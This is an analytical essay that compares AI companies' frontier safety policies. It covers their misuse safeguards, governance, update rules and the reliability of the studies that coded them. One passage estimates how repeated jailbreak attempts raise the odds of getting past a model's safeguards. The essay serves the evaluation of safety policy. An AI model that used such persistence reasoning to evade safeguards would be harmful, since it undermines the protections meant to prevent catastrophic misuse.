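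The version of Anthropic's policy that METR coded sets a standard for safeguards. Once a model needs ASL-3 protections, the company must show that its safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse. This includes simulating attacks and showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. G42's safeguards should resist stronger attacks at each higher level. At level 2, even a determined person should not be able to reliably get advice on weapons of mass destruction. Level 3 safeguards should resist sophisticated attacks, and level 4 safeguards should resist concerted attacks with state support. Setting a standard leaves a company free to change its techniques as attackers adapt.

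Google DeepMind's policy describes a decision process. Staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before the company releases the model externally. The policy lists only techniques that the safeguards "may include", and the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI's process is more structured. For each plausible route to severe harm, the company chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a pass mark. But it sets the pass marks when it prepares a deployment, so they don't appear in the policy.

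Cohere, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a "yes" for safeguards, but their policies differ on what happens if someone finds a reliable way around those safeguards a week after a release. Cohere could still be using every technique on its list. Anthropic would have to find and fix the problem before it meaningfully helped anyone cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind "may" update its safeguards and its safety case if its monitoring makes this necessary.

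Stelling and colleagues score the techniques and the standards separately. The table gives both scores and summarizes the passages METR quotes.

| Policy | Main content | Score for measures | Score for standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Standard: withstand persistent misuse | 40% | 50% |
| OpenAI | Process: safeguards and a pass mark for each route to harm | 40% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Process: an approved safety case | 40% | 50% |
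| G42 | Standard: four levels, by strength of attack | 30% | 50% |
| Meta | Standard: reduce the risk to "moderate" | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | Standard: keep the risk at "medium"; also a list | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | List: five groups of techniques | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | List: layers of safeguards at critical steps towards harm | 19% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | List: limits on fine-tuning in one product | 19% | 10% |
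| Magic | List: two examples, with the rest to follow | 15% | 25% |
| Cohere | List: filters, classifiers and human review | 15% | 10% |
| Naver | Standard: safeguards "proven effective" | 10% | 10% |

The scores for measures range from 10% to 40%. As with security measures, description counts for 60% of the score and evidence for 40%. The three leaders each scored 50% for description and 25% for evidence (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40), and no company scored higher on either. Anthropic lost marks for describing its ASL-3 safeguards mainly as outcomes, and OpenAI for listing "potential" safeguards without committing to them.

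A company can write a standard with little content. Meta scores only 10% because it doesn't define "moderate". Amazon scores 50% even though it mostly lists techniques, presumably because it also says its safeguards must prevent anyone from eliciting the dangerous capability.

### Why no policy has a firm number

Stelling and colleagues also looked for numerical standards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). No company scores above 10%.

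xAI comes closest, with its limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted queries that a model answers, but it scores 0%. Perhaps the researchers treated that limit as a measure of the model's danger, or gave it no credit because of xAI's discretionary language. The score seems harsh either way, since a minimum refusal rate is one of their own examples of a numerical standard.

Even with a high refusal rate, a safeguard can fail against repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success after 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14) and a 90% chance after 45. If the chance per attempt were 1%, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance, which would still take only an afternoon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a user after the first few, but a useful standard would still need to specify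 the attacker's effort as well as the success rate. xAI gives only a rate, while Anthropic required safeguards to withstand persistent effort but didn't set a rate.

In version 3.4, Anthropic's firm promise is now to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It presents the broader standard as a recommendation to the whole industry. That standard requires a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. Both the old and new wording earn a "yes" under METR's definition.

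The new policy also includes a measurable comparison. As part of its plan for models that automate research, Anthropic will improve its internal testing until its own testers are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. However, this target applies to the testers' skill, and a company's safeguards could be weak even if its testers were excellent.

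In version 3.1 of its policy, Google DeepMind keeps its existing process and adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels. A model that reaches a tracked level must be assessed for the risk that remains after mitigation, but only the higher, "critical" levels require a safety case. When assessing misuse risk, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

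### Seven kinds of governance

Dividing METR's accountability element into seven components shows how little the twelve policies share:

- A responsible officer is an executive in charge of managing the risks that the policy covers.
- A risk committee is a group of managers who meet regularly to oversee those risks.
- An advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but other people decide.
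- Board oversight means that a committee of the company's directors supervises decisions about risk.
- Internal audit means that employees who don't manage the risks check the work of those who do.
- Protected reporting lets staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Disclosure covers what the company tells the public, other developers and governments.

The grid's component scores come from the appendix to Stelling and colleagues' paper, and its overall scores come from the main text. Five of the overall scores are one to four points higher in the appendix. The disclosure score is the average of three criteria: reporting on risks, describing the governance structure and sharing information. The overall score also covers other criteria, such as how the company decides whether to release a model.

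| Policy | Officer | Risk committee | Advisory group | Board | Internal audit | Staff reporting | Disclosure | Overall governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 90% | 72% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 72% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 53% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 58% | 24% |
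| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 37% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 22% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 17% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 37% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 15% | 11% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 7% |

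If a company must score at least 50% on a component to count as having it, only 16 of the 84 company-component pairs qualify (19%). One company has a responsible officer, one has a risk committee and one has an advisory group. Two have board oversight, two have internal audit, four have protected reporting and five have adequate disclosure. Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere have none of the seven components.

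The main text also gives some different component scores. For example, it gives Microsoft 50% for internal audit and G42 either 10% or 25%. Using the lower scores for G42 would reduce the count from 16 to 15.

All 66 pairs of policies match on accountability in METR's table, but only 14 pairs share any of the seven components at the 50% level.

Naver and xAI, for example, both have a "yes". According to the passages METR quotes, Naver's staff discuss possible risks in a "Future AI Center", a working group chooses which ones to raise, and the board or its risk management committee decides what to do. xAI assigns owners to risks, protects whistleblowers who contact government agencies about imminent threats, and lists steps it "may" take in an emergency. No component appears in both sets of passages. In the grid, the two companies overlap only on disclosure, where every company gets some credit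 and both score below 40%.

Naver's policy describes how an engineer's concern that a model is unsafe can reach the board, but it scores 0% on protecting the engineer. xAI's policy gives some protection to engineers who raise such a concern but scores 0% on board oversight.

METR's definition of accountability also seems stricter than its coding. The definition requires both internal and external oversight, but the passages METR quotes for Naver and NVIDIA describe only internal arrangements. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes only a passage about sharing information with governments and other organisations, which the company "aims" to do or "may" consider. Google DeepMind's internal reviews of safety cases would better support its "yes" for accountability, but METR quotes them under deployment mitigations.

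### What the high scores cover

The names of these bodies can be misleading. G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board" consists of four executives, including the general counsel, and is not a board of directors. G42 scores 90% for this body as a risk committee but 0% for board oversight. The executives can monitor the company's models closely, but they are part of the management that a board of directors would supervise.

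OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI scores 90% for this group because its policy sets out what the group reviews and recommends. It scores 50% on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, because its leadership can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check, since it can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

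Naver receives the same 90% for board oversight based on much less text. It says that the board "(or the risk management committee)" makes final decisions, without specifying which. If the directors approve a release themselves, they are also not well placed to review that decision independently. OpenAI's arrangement, in which managers decide and directors can overrule them, seems closer to what the criterion is meant to reward.

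Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company follows the policy. Stelling and colleagues rate the position at 75%, partly because it isn't clear whether the officer makes risk decisions or checks other people's. Banks usually separate these two jobs, because someone who has approved a decision has a reason to defend it.

The seven components also leave out some good practices. NVIDIA scores 75% for building awareness of risk into everyday work, and it commits to regular safety drills. That is why its overall score is 23%, above the median, even though it doesn't reach 50% on any of the seven. Disclosure, the most common component, makes up only 5% of the overall governance score, so companies get little credit for publicly describing weak arrangements.

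### Governance in the current versions

Some changes since METR's edition strengthen the policies, and others weaken them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy strengthens staff reporting. Employees can choose who receives a report of possible noncompliance, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on such reports. At least 200 employees will also see the company's unredacted risk reports, which makes it harder for the company to publish a misleading version.

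However, Anthropic's list of governance commitments no longer includes two promises from version 2.2: to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard, and to run exercises for emergencies such as a theft of model weights. A yes-or-no entry for accountability does not show the gains or the losses.

Google DeepMind's framework became less specific about governance before adding detail again. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. Version 3.1, the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026, has a new section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and says that the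 company still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Microsoft, Meta, Naver and xAI have already replaced the policy versions scored in the grid. OpenAI's entries may soon need checking too, because the company announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

### Updates: a date, a name or neither

METR's definition of the updating element includes both an intention to update the policy and a protocol for doing so. A company that wants to be held to such a protocol could specify when it will review the policy and who must approve changes. The table shows any review schedules and approval requirements in the passages METR quotes under this element.

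| Policy | When | Who reviews or approves changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Discussion every six months | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Review at least once a year | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides |
| G42 | External review every year | The Governance Board proposes and an executive committee approves |
| Google DeepMind | At least once a year | "Appropriate" governance bodies, not named |
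| Amazon | At least once a year | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Board of directors, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Magic | Not stated | Board of directors, with advice from outside experts |
| Naver | "Continuously" | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | "Regularly" | Not stated |
| Meta | "In the future" | Not stated |
| Cohere | As it develops new best practices | Not stated |
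| xAI | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Microsoft, OpenAI and G42 give both a fixed interval and a named reviewer or approver. Seven companies, including these three, give at least one. The other five say little more than that they will update the policy, or intend to, and it is hard to see what protocol METR found there. The element therefore appears in three, seven or twelve policies, depending on how much of the definition a coder applies.

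A fixed review interval makes a company reconsider its policy even when nobody is pressing it to, but the review doesn't have to lead to changes. By September 2026, two of the five companies with a fixed interval had published a new version, compared with three of the five that gave neither an interval nor an approver.

An interval between updates can also be too long for a technology that changes quickly. G42 partly deals with this by tying updates to its models' abilities. Once a model reaches one of G42's thresholds, the company must define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards and security. Google DeepMind will update its framework sooner than planned if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

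Naming an approver matters most when a company wants to loosen its policy. Magic's passage, which is mainly about this case, allows the company to raise the benchmark scores that trigger its safety tests if public evidence emerges that more capable models are safe to spread freely. Magic's board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. Cohere and NVIDIA could make a similar change without breaking any promise about who must approve it.

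California's law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so a fixed review interval will distinguish fewer policies in future. The law's rule on updates doesn't specify who must approve a change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still requires the board to approve changes, and Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect.

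## Would other coders reach the same result?

METR counts NVIDIA's remark about pausing development "when necessary" as a commitment to halt, but another careful reader might not. Researchers usually test how much a result depends on the reader by having two or more people code the same texts separately. Inter-coder reliability is how closely their answers match, corrected for chance. It can be measured only if the coders are coding for the same things.

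### What receives a code

The unit of coding is the piece of text that gets a code, which can be a whole document, a passage or a single commitment. METR codes a whole policy "yes" if it contains one suitable passage, so a longer policy has more chances to qualify. Stelling and colleagues also score whole policies, but on 65 narrower criteria, while Zhu codes single commitments.

Coders can agree on what a policy means and still get different results if they divide its sentences differently. Suppose a policy has three firm commitments and one discretionary sentence: "We may share test results with governments, outside researchers and other developers." A coder who counts that sentence as one commitment finds that one in four commitments is discretionary, or 25%. A coder who counts each recipient separately finds three in six, or 50%.

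Zhu found that developers did not fully announce 64% of changes when counted by commitment, but 49% when counted by section. The section figure is lower because a section passed if the developer had announced any one of its changes. When a section passed only if at least half of its changes were fully announced, the figure was 58%. The commitment figure is more useful to a reader who cares about one particular promise, and the section figures to someone reading the whole document.

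A codebook can reduce this problem with rules about where a unit begins and ends. Zhu's codebook counts a sentence as a commitment only if the company, or a named role within it, is the subject. Items listed after "including" are part of the commitment, so dropping one is a material change, while items after "for example" are only illustrations.

### Correcting for chance

About 82% of the entries in METR's table are "yes", so two coders could agree often without reading the policies. If each answered "yes" at random 82% of the time, they would match on about 70% of entries (0.82² + 0.18²).

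Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Here is a case in which two coders each say "yes" to 11 of 12 policies and disagree on two:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Coder A: no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
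| Total | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The two coders agree on 10 of 12 policies, or 83%. The probability that both would say "yes" by chance is 11/12 × 11/12, and the probability that both would say "no" is 1/12 × 1/12, so the agreement expected by chance is 122/144, or 85%. Kappa is therefore (120/144 − 122/144) ÷ (22/144), or about −0.09.

The two coders agree on ten of the twelve policies, but each found exactly one policy that lacked the element, and they chose different ones. Anyone using the table to find the policy that lacks it would get a different answer depending on which coder filled it in.

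The result is also fragile. If Coder B had marked "no" for the same policy as Coder A, kappa would have been 1. With only twelve policies, moving a single "no" can raise kappa from below zero to 1, so the kappa for one element means little by itself.

If both coders find an element in all twelve policies, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This would happen for deployment mitigations, accountability and updating if a second coder agreed with all of METR's entries. Their complete agreement would not show whether they could recognise a policy that lacked the element.

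*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the coders gave 24 answers, 22 "yes" and 2 "no". Two answers drawn at random would differ 15.9% of the time (2 × 22/24 × 2/23). The coders differed on 2 of 12 policies, or 16.7%, so alpha is 1 − 16.7/15.9, or about −0.05.

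Caban (2026) explains in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed coders who both code every item, while alpha allows any number of coders and missing answers. Alpha can also count large disagreements as worse than small ones, which would suit SaferAI's percentage scale, where 0% against 90% is a more serious disagreement than 25% against 50%.

Krippendorff's minimum agreement coefficient for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Caban proposes at least 0.70 for scoring risks and at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system or has complied with a rule. These cut-offs are conventions, and a coefficient based on a few policies could easily fall on either side of them.

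### When nearly every answer is "yes"

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every answer was "yes". When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, the same 88% agreement gave a kappa of 0.77.

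They suggest also reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Agreement on "no" is twice the number of items both coders marked "no", divided by the total number of "no" answers the two coders gave. For the left eyes, agreement was 22% on "no" and 94% on "yes".

The table below adds three comparisons using METR's entries. Two check its halting entries against the stricter rule that a policy must state both a trigger and a firm duty to stop. The third compares its March and December 2025 tables for the eight developers that issued no newly labelled version of their policy between those dates.

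| Comparison | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on "yes" | Agreement on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two coders above | 83% | 85% | −0.09 | 91% | 0% |
| Dogs' left eyes | 88% | 86% | 0.18 | 94% | 22% |
| Halting deployment, METR and strict rule | 67% | 54% | 0.27 | 75% | 50% |
| Halting development, METR and strict rule | 83% | 50% | 0.67 | 86% | 80% |
| METR's March and December entries, eight policies | 94% | 62% | 0.85 | 96% | 89% |

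Halting development has the same raw agreement as the invented example, 10 of 12, but a much higher kappa. Under the strict rule, two of METR's eight "yes" entries change to "no", and all four "no" entries stay the same. These two rows compare different rules, so they show how much the choice of rule affects the coding, not how consistently two people would apply the same rule.

When most answers in a table are "yes", a high percentage of agreement and a low kappa are both weak evidence of how carefully the coders worked, because there are too few "no" answers. Adding documents that probably lack some elements, such as those from IBM and Samsung, would test the coders better than adding another policy like Anthropic's.

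### How METR and SaferAI coded the policies

METR doesn't say in its introduction, conclusion or notes who filled in its table, how many people did so or how they settled doubtful cases. It also gives no measure of agreement between coders. It acknowledges in a note that it may have overlooked relevant elements.

METR's two 2025 editions provide a rough, accidental test. For the eight developers in the last row of the table, METR kept 68 of its 72 entries, which is reassuring. But METR may have started from the March table instead of coding the policies again, which would make its coding look more consistent than it is. All four changes were from "no" to "yes", although only 20 of the 72 entries had been "no", so METR may have become more lenient or mainly rechecked the "no" entries.

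SaferAI explains more of its process. One researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and Stelling and colleagues "iterated until disagreements were minimal". They report no reliability coefficient in their account of the method or its limitations, though they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some passages.

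This kind of review catches mistakes, but it can't show what scores a second person would have given independently. The reviewers started from someone else's scores, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Discussion before publication also removed most of the disagreement that a reliability coefficient would measure.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which maps the AI risks that insurance policies cover, used a more demanding procedure. Three people each coded every cell independently, using the same evidence and rules, and discussed their disagreements only afterwards. They used language models to help find sources, but not to decide the codes.

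Dividing the work by dimension also makes SaferAI's results harder to compare across dimensions. The companies' best provisions score much higher on governance than on the other three dimensions. Some of that gap could come from a more generous scorer, since the reviewers checked for consistency between companies. This effect is probably small, though, because the medians are similar in all four dimensions.

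Small differences in judgement could still change the ranking. On a criterion of average weight, a step from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to a company's total. A scorer who rated Microsoft one step higher on ten such criteria would raise its total from 18% to about 22%, just above Meta's 21%. Scoring every company equally generously would change the totals but probably not the order.

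An outside scorer would be most useful for G42, because SaferAI had a disclosed role in writing the company's policy. G42 leads Meta by three points, or about eight such steps.

Papers in neighbouring fields often omit an agreement coefficient too. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

### A study coded mainly by language models

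Zhu reports far more about reliability than METR or SaferAI do. An Anthropic Claude model helped with the first coding of 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. To test the result, Zhu had the same model code all 710 three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

The table gives alpha for whether a change was material and for whether the developer announced it fully, partially or not at all.

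| Comparison | Material | Announced, all rows | Announced, only where there was a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three repeat codings with each other | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| The repeat codings with Zhu's final codes | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Two other Claude models with Zhu's final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | Not given | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The 0.86 overstates agreement because many rows required no judgement about announcements. If a change was immaterial, or the developer was xAI, which published no account of its revisions, the code followed automatically. When the last column leaves those rows out, the figures for the two other models fall below Krippendorff's minimum, although only 33 rows remain and the uncertainty is wide (roughly 0.3 to 0.8).

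The agreement with the final codes is also partly a result of how Zhu revised them. At first, the alpha between the repeat codings and Zhu's codes on announcements was only 0.69 to 0.71 across all rows. Zhu then re-examined all 249 rows where any repeat coding disagreed with the existing codes, had new copies of the model code those rows blind, and revised many of the codes.

In that blind coding, the model and Zhu agreed on 93% of the codes for whether a change was material, but alpha was 0.43. Alpha was low because about 93% of these changes were material, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 87%.

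The revision lowered the strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, from 67% to 64%. It lowered the lenient rate, which doesn't count them as silent, from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where a coder draws the line between those two codes, but the strict rate doesn't, because it counts both as silent.

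For the final codes, the results are fairly similar when a different model does the coding. In the sample of fifty, the strict rate was 58% with Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% with the other two models' codes. In all three codings, most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

A larger gap is that no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently, and Claude models may share misreadings. Another is that the models received a list of commitments that Zhu's first coding had already separated, so the coefficients don't test whether another coder would have divided the policies into the same 710 units.

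### Models and human experts on government documents

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of the Japan AI Safety Institute compared people with language models from different developers. They used ten documents from governments, international bodies and researchers, including an American executive order, a South Korean law and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. They did not test any company's safety policy.

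Five models compared the British agenda with each of the other nine documents across fifteen categories, such as security, data quality and transparency. For each category, a model summarised both documents and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs. On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points.

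A gap of that size could change "partial overlap" to "largely aligned" or "slight overlap". Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the models are better used to draft comparisons for people to check. They also found that changing the model affected the gap more than changing the human scorer did, and they recommend combining several models. The finding about models is a reason to be careful with high agreement among models from a single company.

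The human scores were also an imperfect standard. Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement between the three researchers as high, but the researchers' published scores differ by 0.8 points on average. If we treat the steps of the scale as equal, alpha for those scores is about 0.65, just under Krippendorff's minimum. The researchers also worked from the models' summaries and from lists extracted by another model, so they might have disagreed more if each had started from the documents.

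The test probably understates what models can do now. All five models were open-weight and weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, and their instructions included no detailed scoring rules or worked examples. Company policies might also be easier to compare, since they are more alike in structure than a law and a research agenda, but only a test on the policies themselves could show whether they are.

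### Consistent but wrong

A coding is reliable if different coders get the same answer. Even a perfectly reliable coding may not be valid, because coders can agree on an answer that doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose the rule for halting development is to answer "yes" if a policy contains the word "pause". Two coders with a search function would always agree. But they would answer "yes" for NVIDIA's vague mention of a pause "when necessary", and could miss a firm promise to "stop" development, the word Meta uses. Better training wouldn't help, because the coders are already following the rule exactly.

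Caban makes the same point about AI agents that developers test on simulated users. If the simulation is unrealistic, judges' agreement about an agent's performance applies only to that simulation.

Rules for doubtful cases can also make coding more reliable while biasing the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a codebook for assessing AI safety papers, which has coders prefer the lower score unless a paper explicitly shows that it meets the criterion. This should help coders agree, but it will underrate good papers that are badly explained. If coders of company safety policies instead preferred the higher score when in doubt, they could agree just as often, but the policies would look more complete.

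Low reliability limits validity. If two coders disagree about whether a policy contains a commitment to halt, either at least one of them is wrong or the definition is too vague for there to be a right answer. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the coding, such as lawyers' judgments about whether the policy would oblige the company to stop in a scenario where safeguards have failed.

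### Records that let a reader check

Besides the exact version of each policy, a reader needs the coding rules, the evidence for each entry and the coders' original answers. The three studies publish different amounts of this:

| Record | METR | Stelling and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | A definition of each element | A checklist for each criterion | A dated codebook with its history of changes |
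| Passages behind the entries | For "yes" entries | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the entries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers before review or discussion | No | Final scores only | Yes, including the repeat codings |
| How disagreements ended | No | A general description | Notes on the disputed rows |

Recording the coder's reasons matters most when the answer is "no", because there may be no passage to quote. METR coded Magic as "no" on halting deployment. Recording the closest passage and why it fell short would show whether METR rejected Magic's promise of mitigations or overlooked it.

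The coders' original answers let readers calculate agreement using whichever measure they prefer. If a model did some of the coding, the record should also include its name and instructions. Zhu publishes the original answers and the script that produces the statistics, so a reader who disagrees with a code can change it and see how the results change.

A proper test would be a fairly small job for METR. A second person would need to code 108 entries from the same twelve files without seeing the first set of answers, and METR would need to publish both sets.

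## When does a shared element show real agreement?

When two companies both get a "yes" for an element, they may have reached the same view about a danger, or they may only have written something under the same heading. Even if a second coder confirmed all 108 of METR's entries, we still wouldn't know which.

### What a coarse table is good for

Companies use different words for similar things. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Microsoft sorts "tracked capabilities" into four levels of risk. METR's term "capability thresholds" covers all of them, so a newcomer can find the matching passage in each policy. A company writing its first policy can use METR's nine headings as a table of contents.

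A comparison can also show that a commitment is feasible. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment is evidence against claims that such commitments are impractical or premature. They also say that some users of a comparison may not need every detail, including investors assessing their exposure to AI risks, businesses that could inherit liability from a model they build on, and civil society groups deciding what to campaign for.

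Coarse comparisons are better for finding gaps than for finding agreement. If a coder accepts any mention of weight security and still finds none in Naver's policy, a closer reading won't uncover a strong promise there, though another Naver document might contain one. A "yes" under the same rule could mean anything from a passing remark to a detailed duty.

METR finds full capability elicitation in seven policies, but the companies' descriptions of it vary widely. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The passage METR quotes from Google DeepMind says the company "seeks to equip" the model with appropriate supporting software, but doesn't mention refusals. Amazon's passage says little more than that the company's process includes "maximal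 capability evaluations".

If a model knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it, OpenAI's method should reveal that knowledge. A tester who followed only the Google DeepMind passage could see the refusals and conclude that the model was harmless. Stelling and colleagues score OpenAI at 90% for justifying its elicitation methods, and five of the twelve companies at 0%.

### Goals, instruments and settings

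Political scientists face the same problem when they ask whether countries' policies are becoming more alike. Knill (2005) defines policy convergence as an increase over time in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy, such as its objectives, instruments or settings. Two countries can both aim for cleaner rivers and both limit factory waste, yet set limits that differ tenfold. Their policies are then similar in objective and instrument but not in setting. Pollitt (2001) makes a similar point about public management reform, where different conceptions of convergence easily lead to different conclusions about its extent.

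In an AI safety policy, the objective might be to keep a model from contributing to a catastrophe, the instrument might be a pause in development, and the settings would include what starts and ends the pause. Most of METR's elements are instruments. METR's table shows that eight companies have some condition for halting development, but not whether they would halt in the same circumstances.

Researchers disagree about which level converges most easily. According to Knill, Hall argues that governments can adjust settings more readily than the ideas behind a policy, but other researchers contest this. *Is there convergence of national environmental policies?* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2011) examined 22 environmental measures in 24 OECD countries from 1970 to 2005. It found that the countries' policies grew more alike and, in particular, that regulations became stricter. Stricter regulations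 don't by themselves show that settings converged, because every country could tighten its limits while the gaps between countries stayed the same.

Convergence is a change over time, so one table can't show it. Average agreement between pairs of policies rose from 67% in METR's March 2025 table to 73% in its December 2025 table, but much of that increase probably came from changes in how METR coded the policies.

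AI ethics offers a close precedent. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines and found convergence around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to implement them. METR's headings are more concrete. "Model weight security" identifies what a company should protect, while people can disagree about what "fairness" refers to. A shared heading in METR's table is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of agreement than a shared ethical principle, though policies that share a heading can still differ in the details.

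### Why policies become similar

Why policies are similar affects what their similarity shows. Bennett's *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991) lists four processes that make policies converge, according to Holzinger and Knill's *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (2005). These are emulation, elite networking, harmonisation, and penetration, in which outside actors force governments to conform. Holzinger and Knill's own list also includes independent problem-solving, in which governments facing the same problem separately arrive at similar answers.

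A shared element would be the best evidence of agreement among AI companies if each company had worked through the problem itself and reached the same conclusion. A company that copies a widely used policy to fit in may have no firm view of its contents, and a company that includes an element because the law requires it may even disagree with that element.

These causes are hard to separate in METR's table. The nine later companies had earlier policies to copy and the Seoul commitments to satisfy, but they also faced many of the same dangers, so some might have chosen similar measures anyway.

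### When the law supplies the headings

METR quotes relevant passages from California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice beside the common elements. The table below summarises these passages, with "None listed" where METR quotes none.

| Element | California's SB 53 | European Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities |
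| Model weight security | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights | Protect models well enough to keep the risks acceptable |
| Deployment mitigations | Describe how the company applies them in light of its risk assessments | Apply safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them |
| Halting deployment | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
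| Halting development | None listed | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Full capability elicitation | None listed | Use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model |
| Timing of evaluations | Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time a new model is deployed | Run lighter tests at set trigger points and a full assessment before release |
| Accountability | Describe internal governance and the use of third-party assessors | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks |
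| Updating the policy | Review it at least once a year and justify material changes | Assess it at least every 12 months and give regulators a changelog with each update |

The Code has counterparts to all nine elements, and California's SB 53 has counterparts to seven. But SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its approach, without specifying details such as how capable a model must be to cross a threshold or which attackers the company's security should stop. Its counterpart to halting deployment only requires a company to describe how it reviews the risks, so a company could comply without promising to withhold a model. The Code is more demanding, but signatories define their own risk tiers, and METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

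Legal duties can make agreement look wider without changing what developers believe. Suppose ten of 20 developers believe in capability thresholds. With no law, eight of these ten include thresholds in their policies, as do two of the ten sceptics, so eight of the ten policies with thresholds come from believers. If a law requires thresholds, all 20 developers include them, but still only ten believe in them, so the share of these policies that come from believers falls to half.

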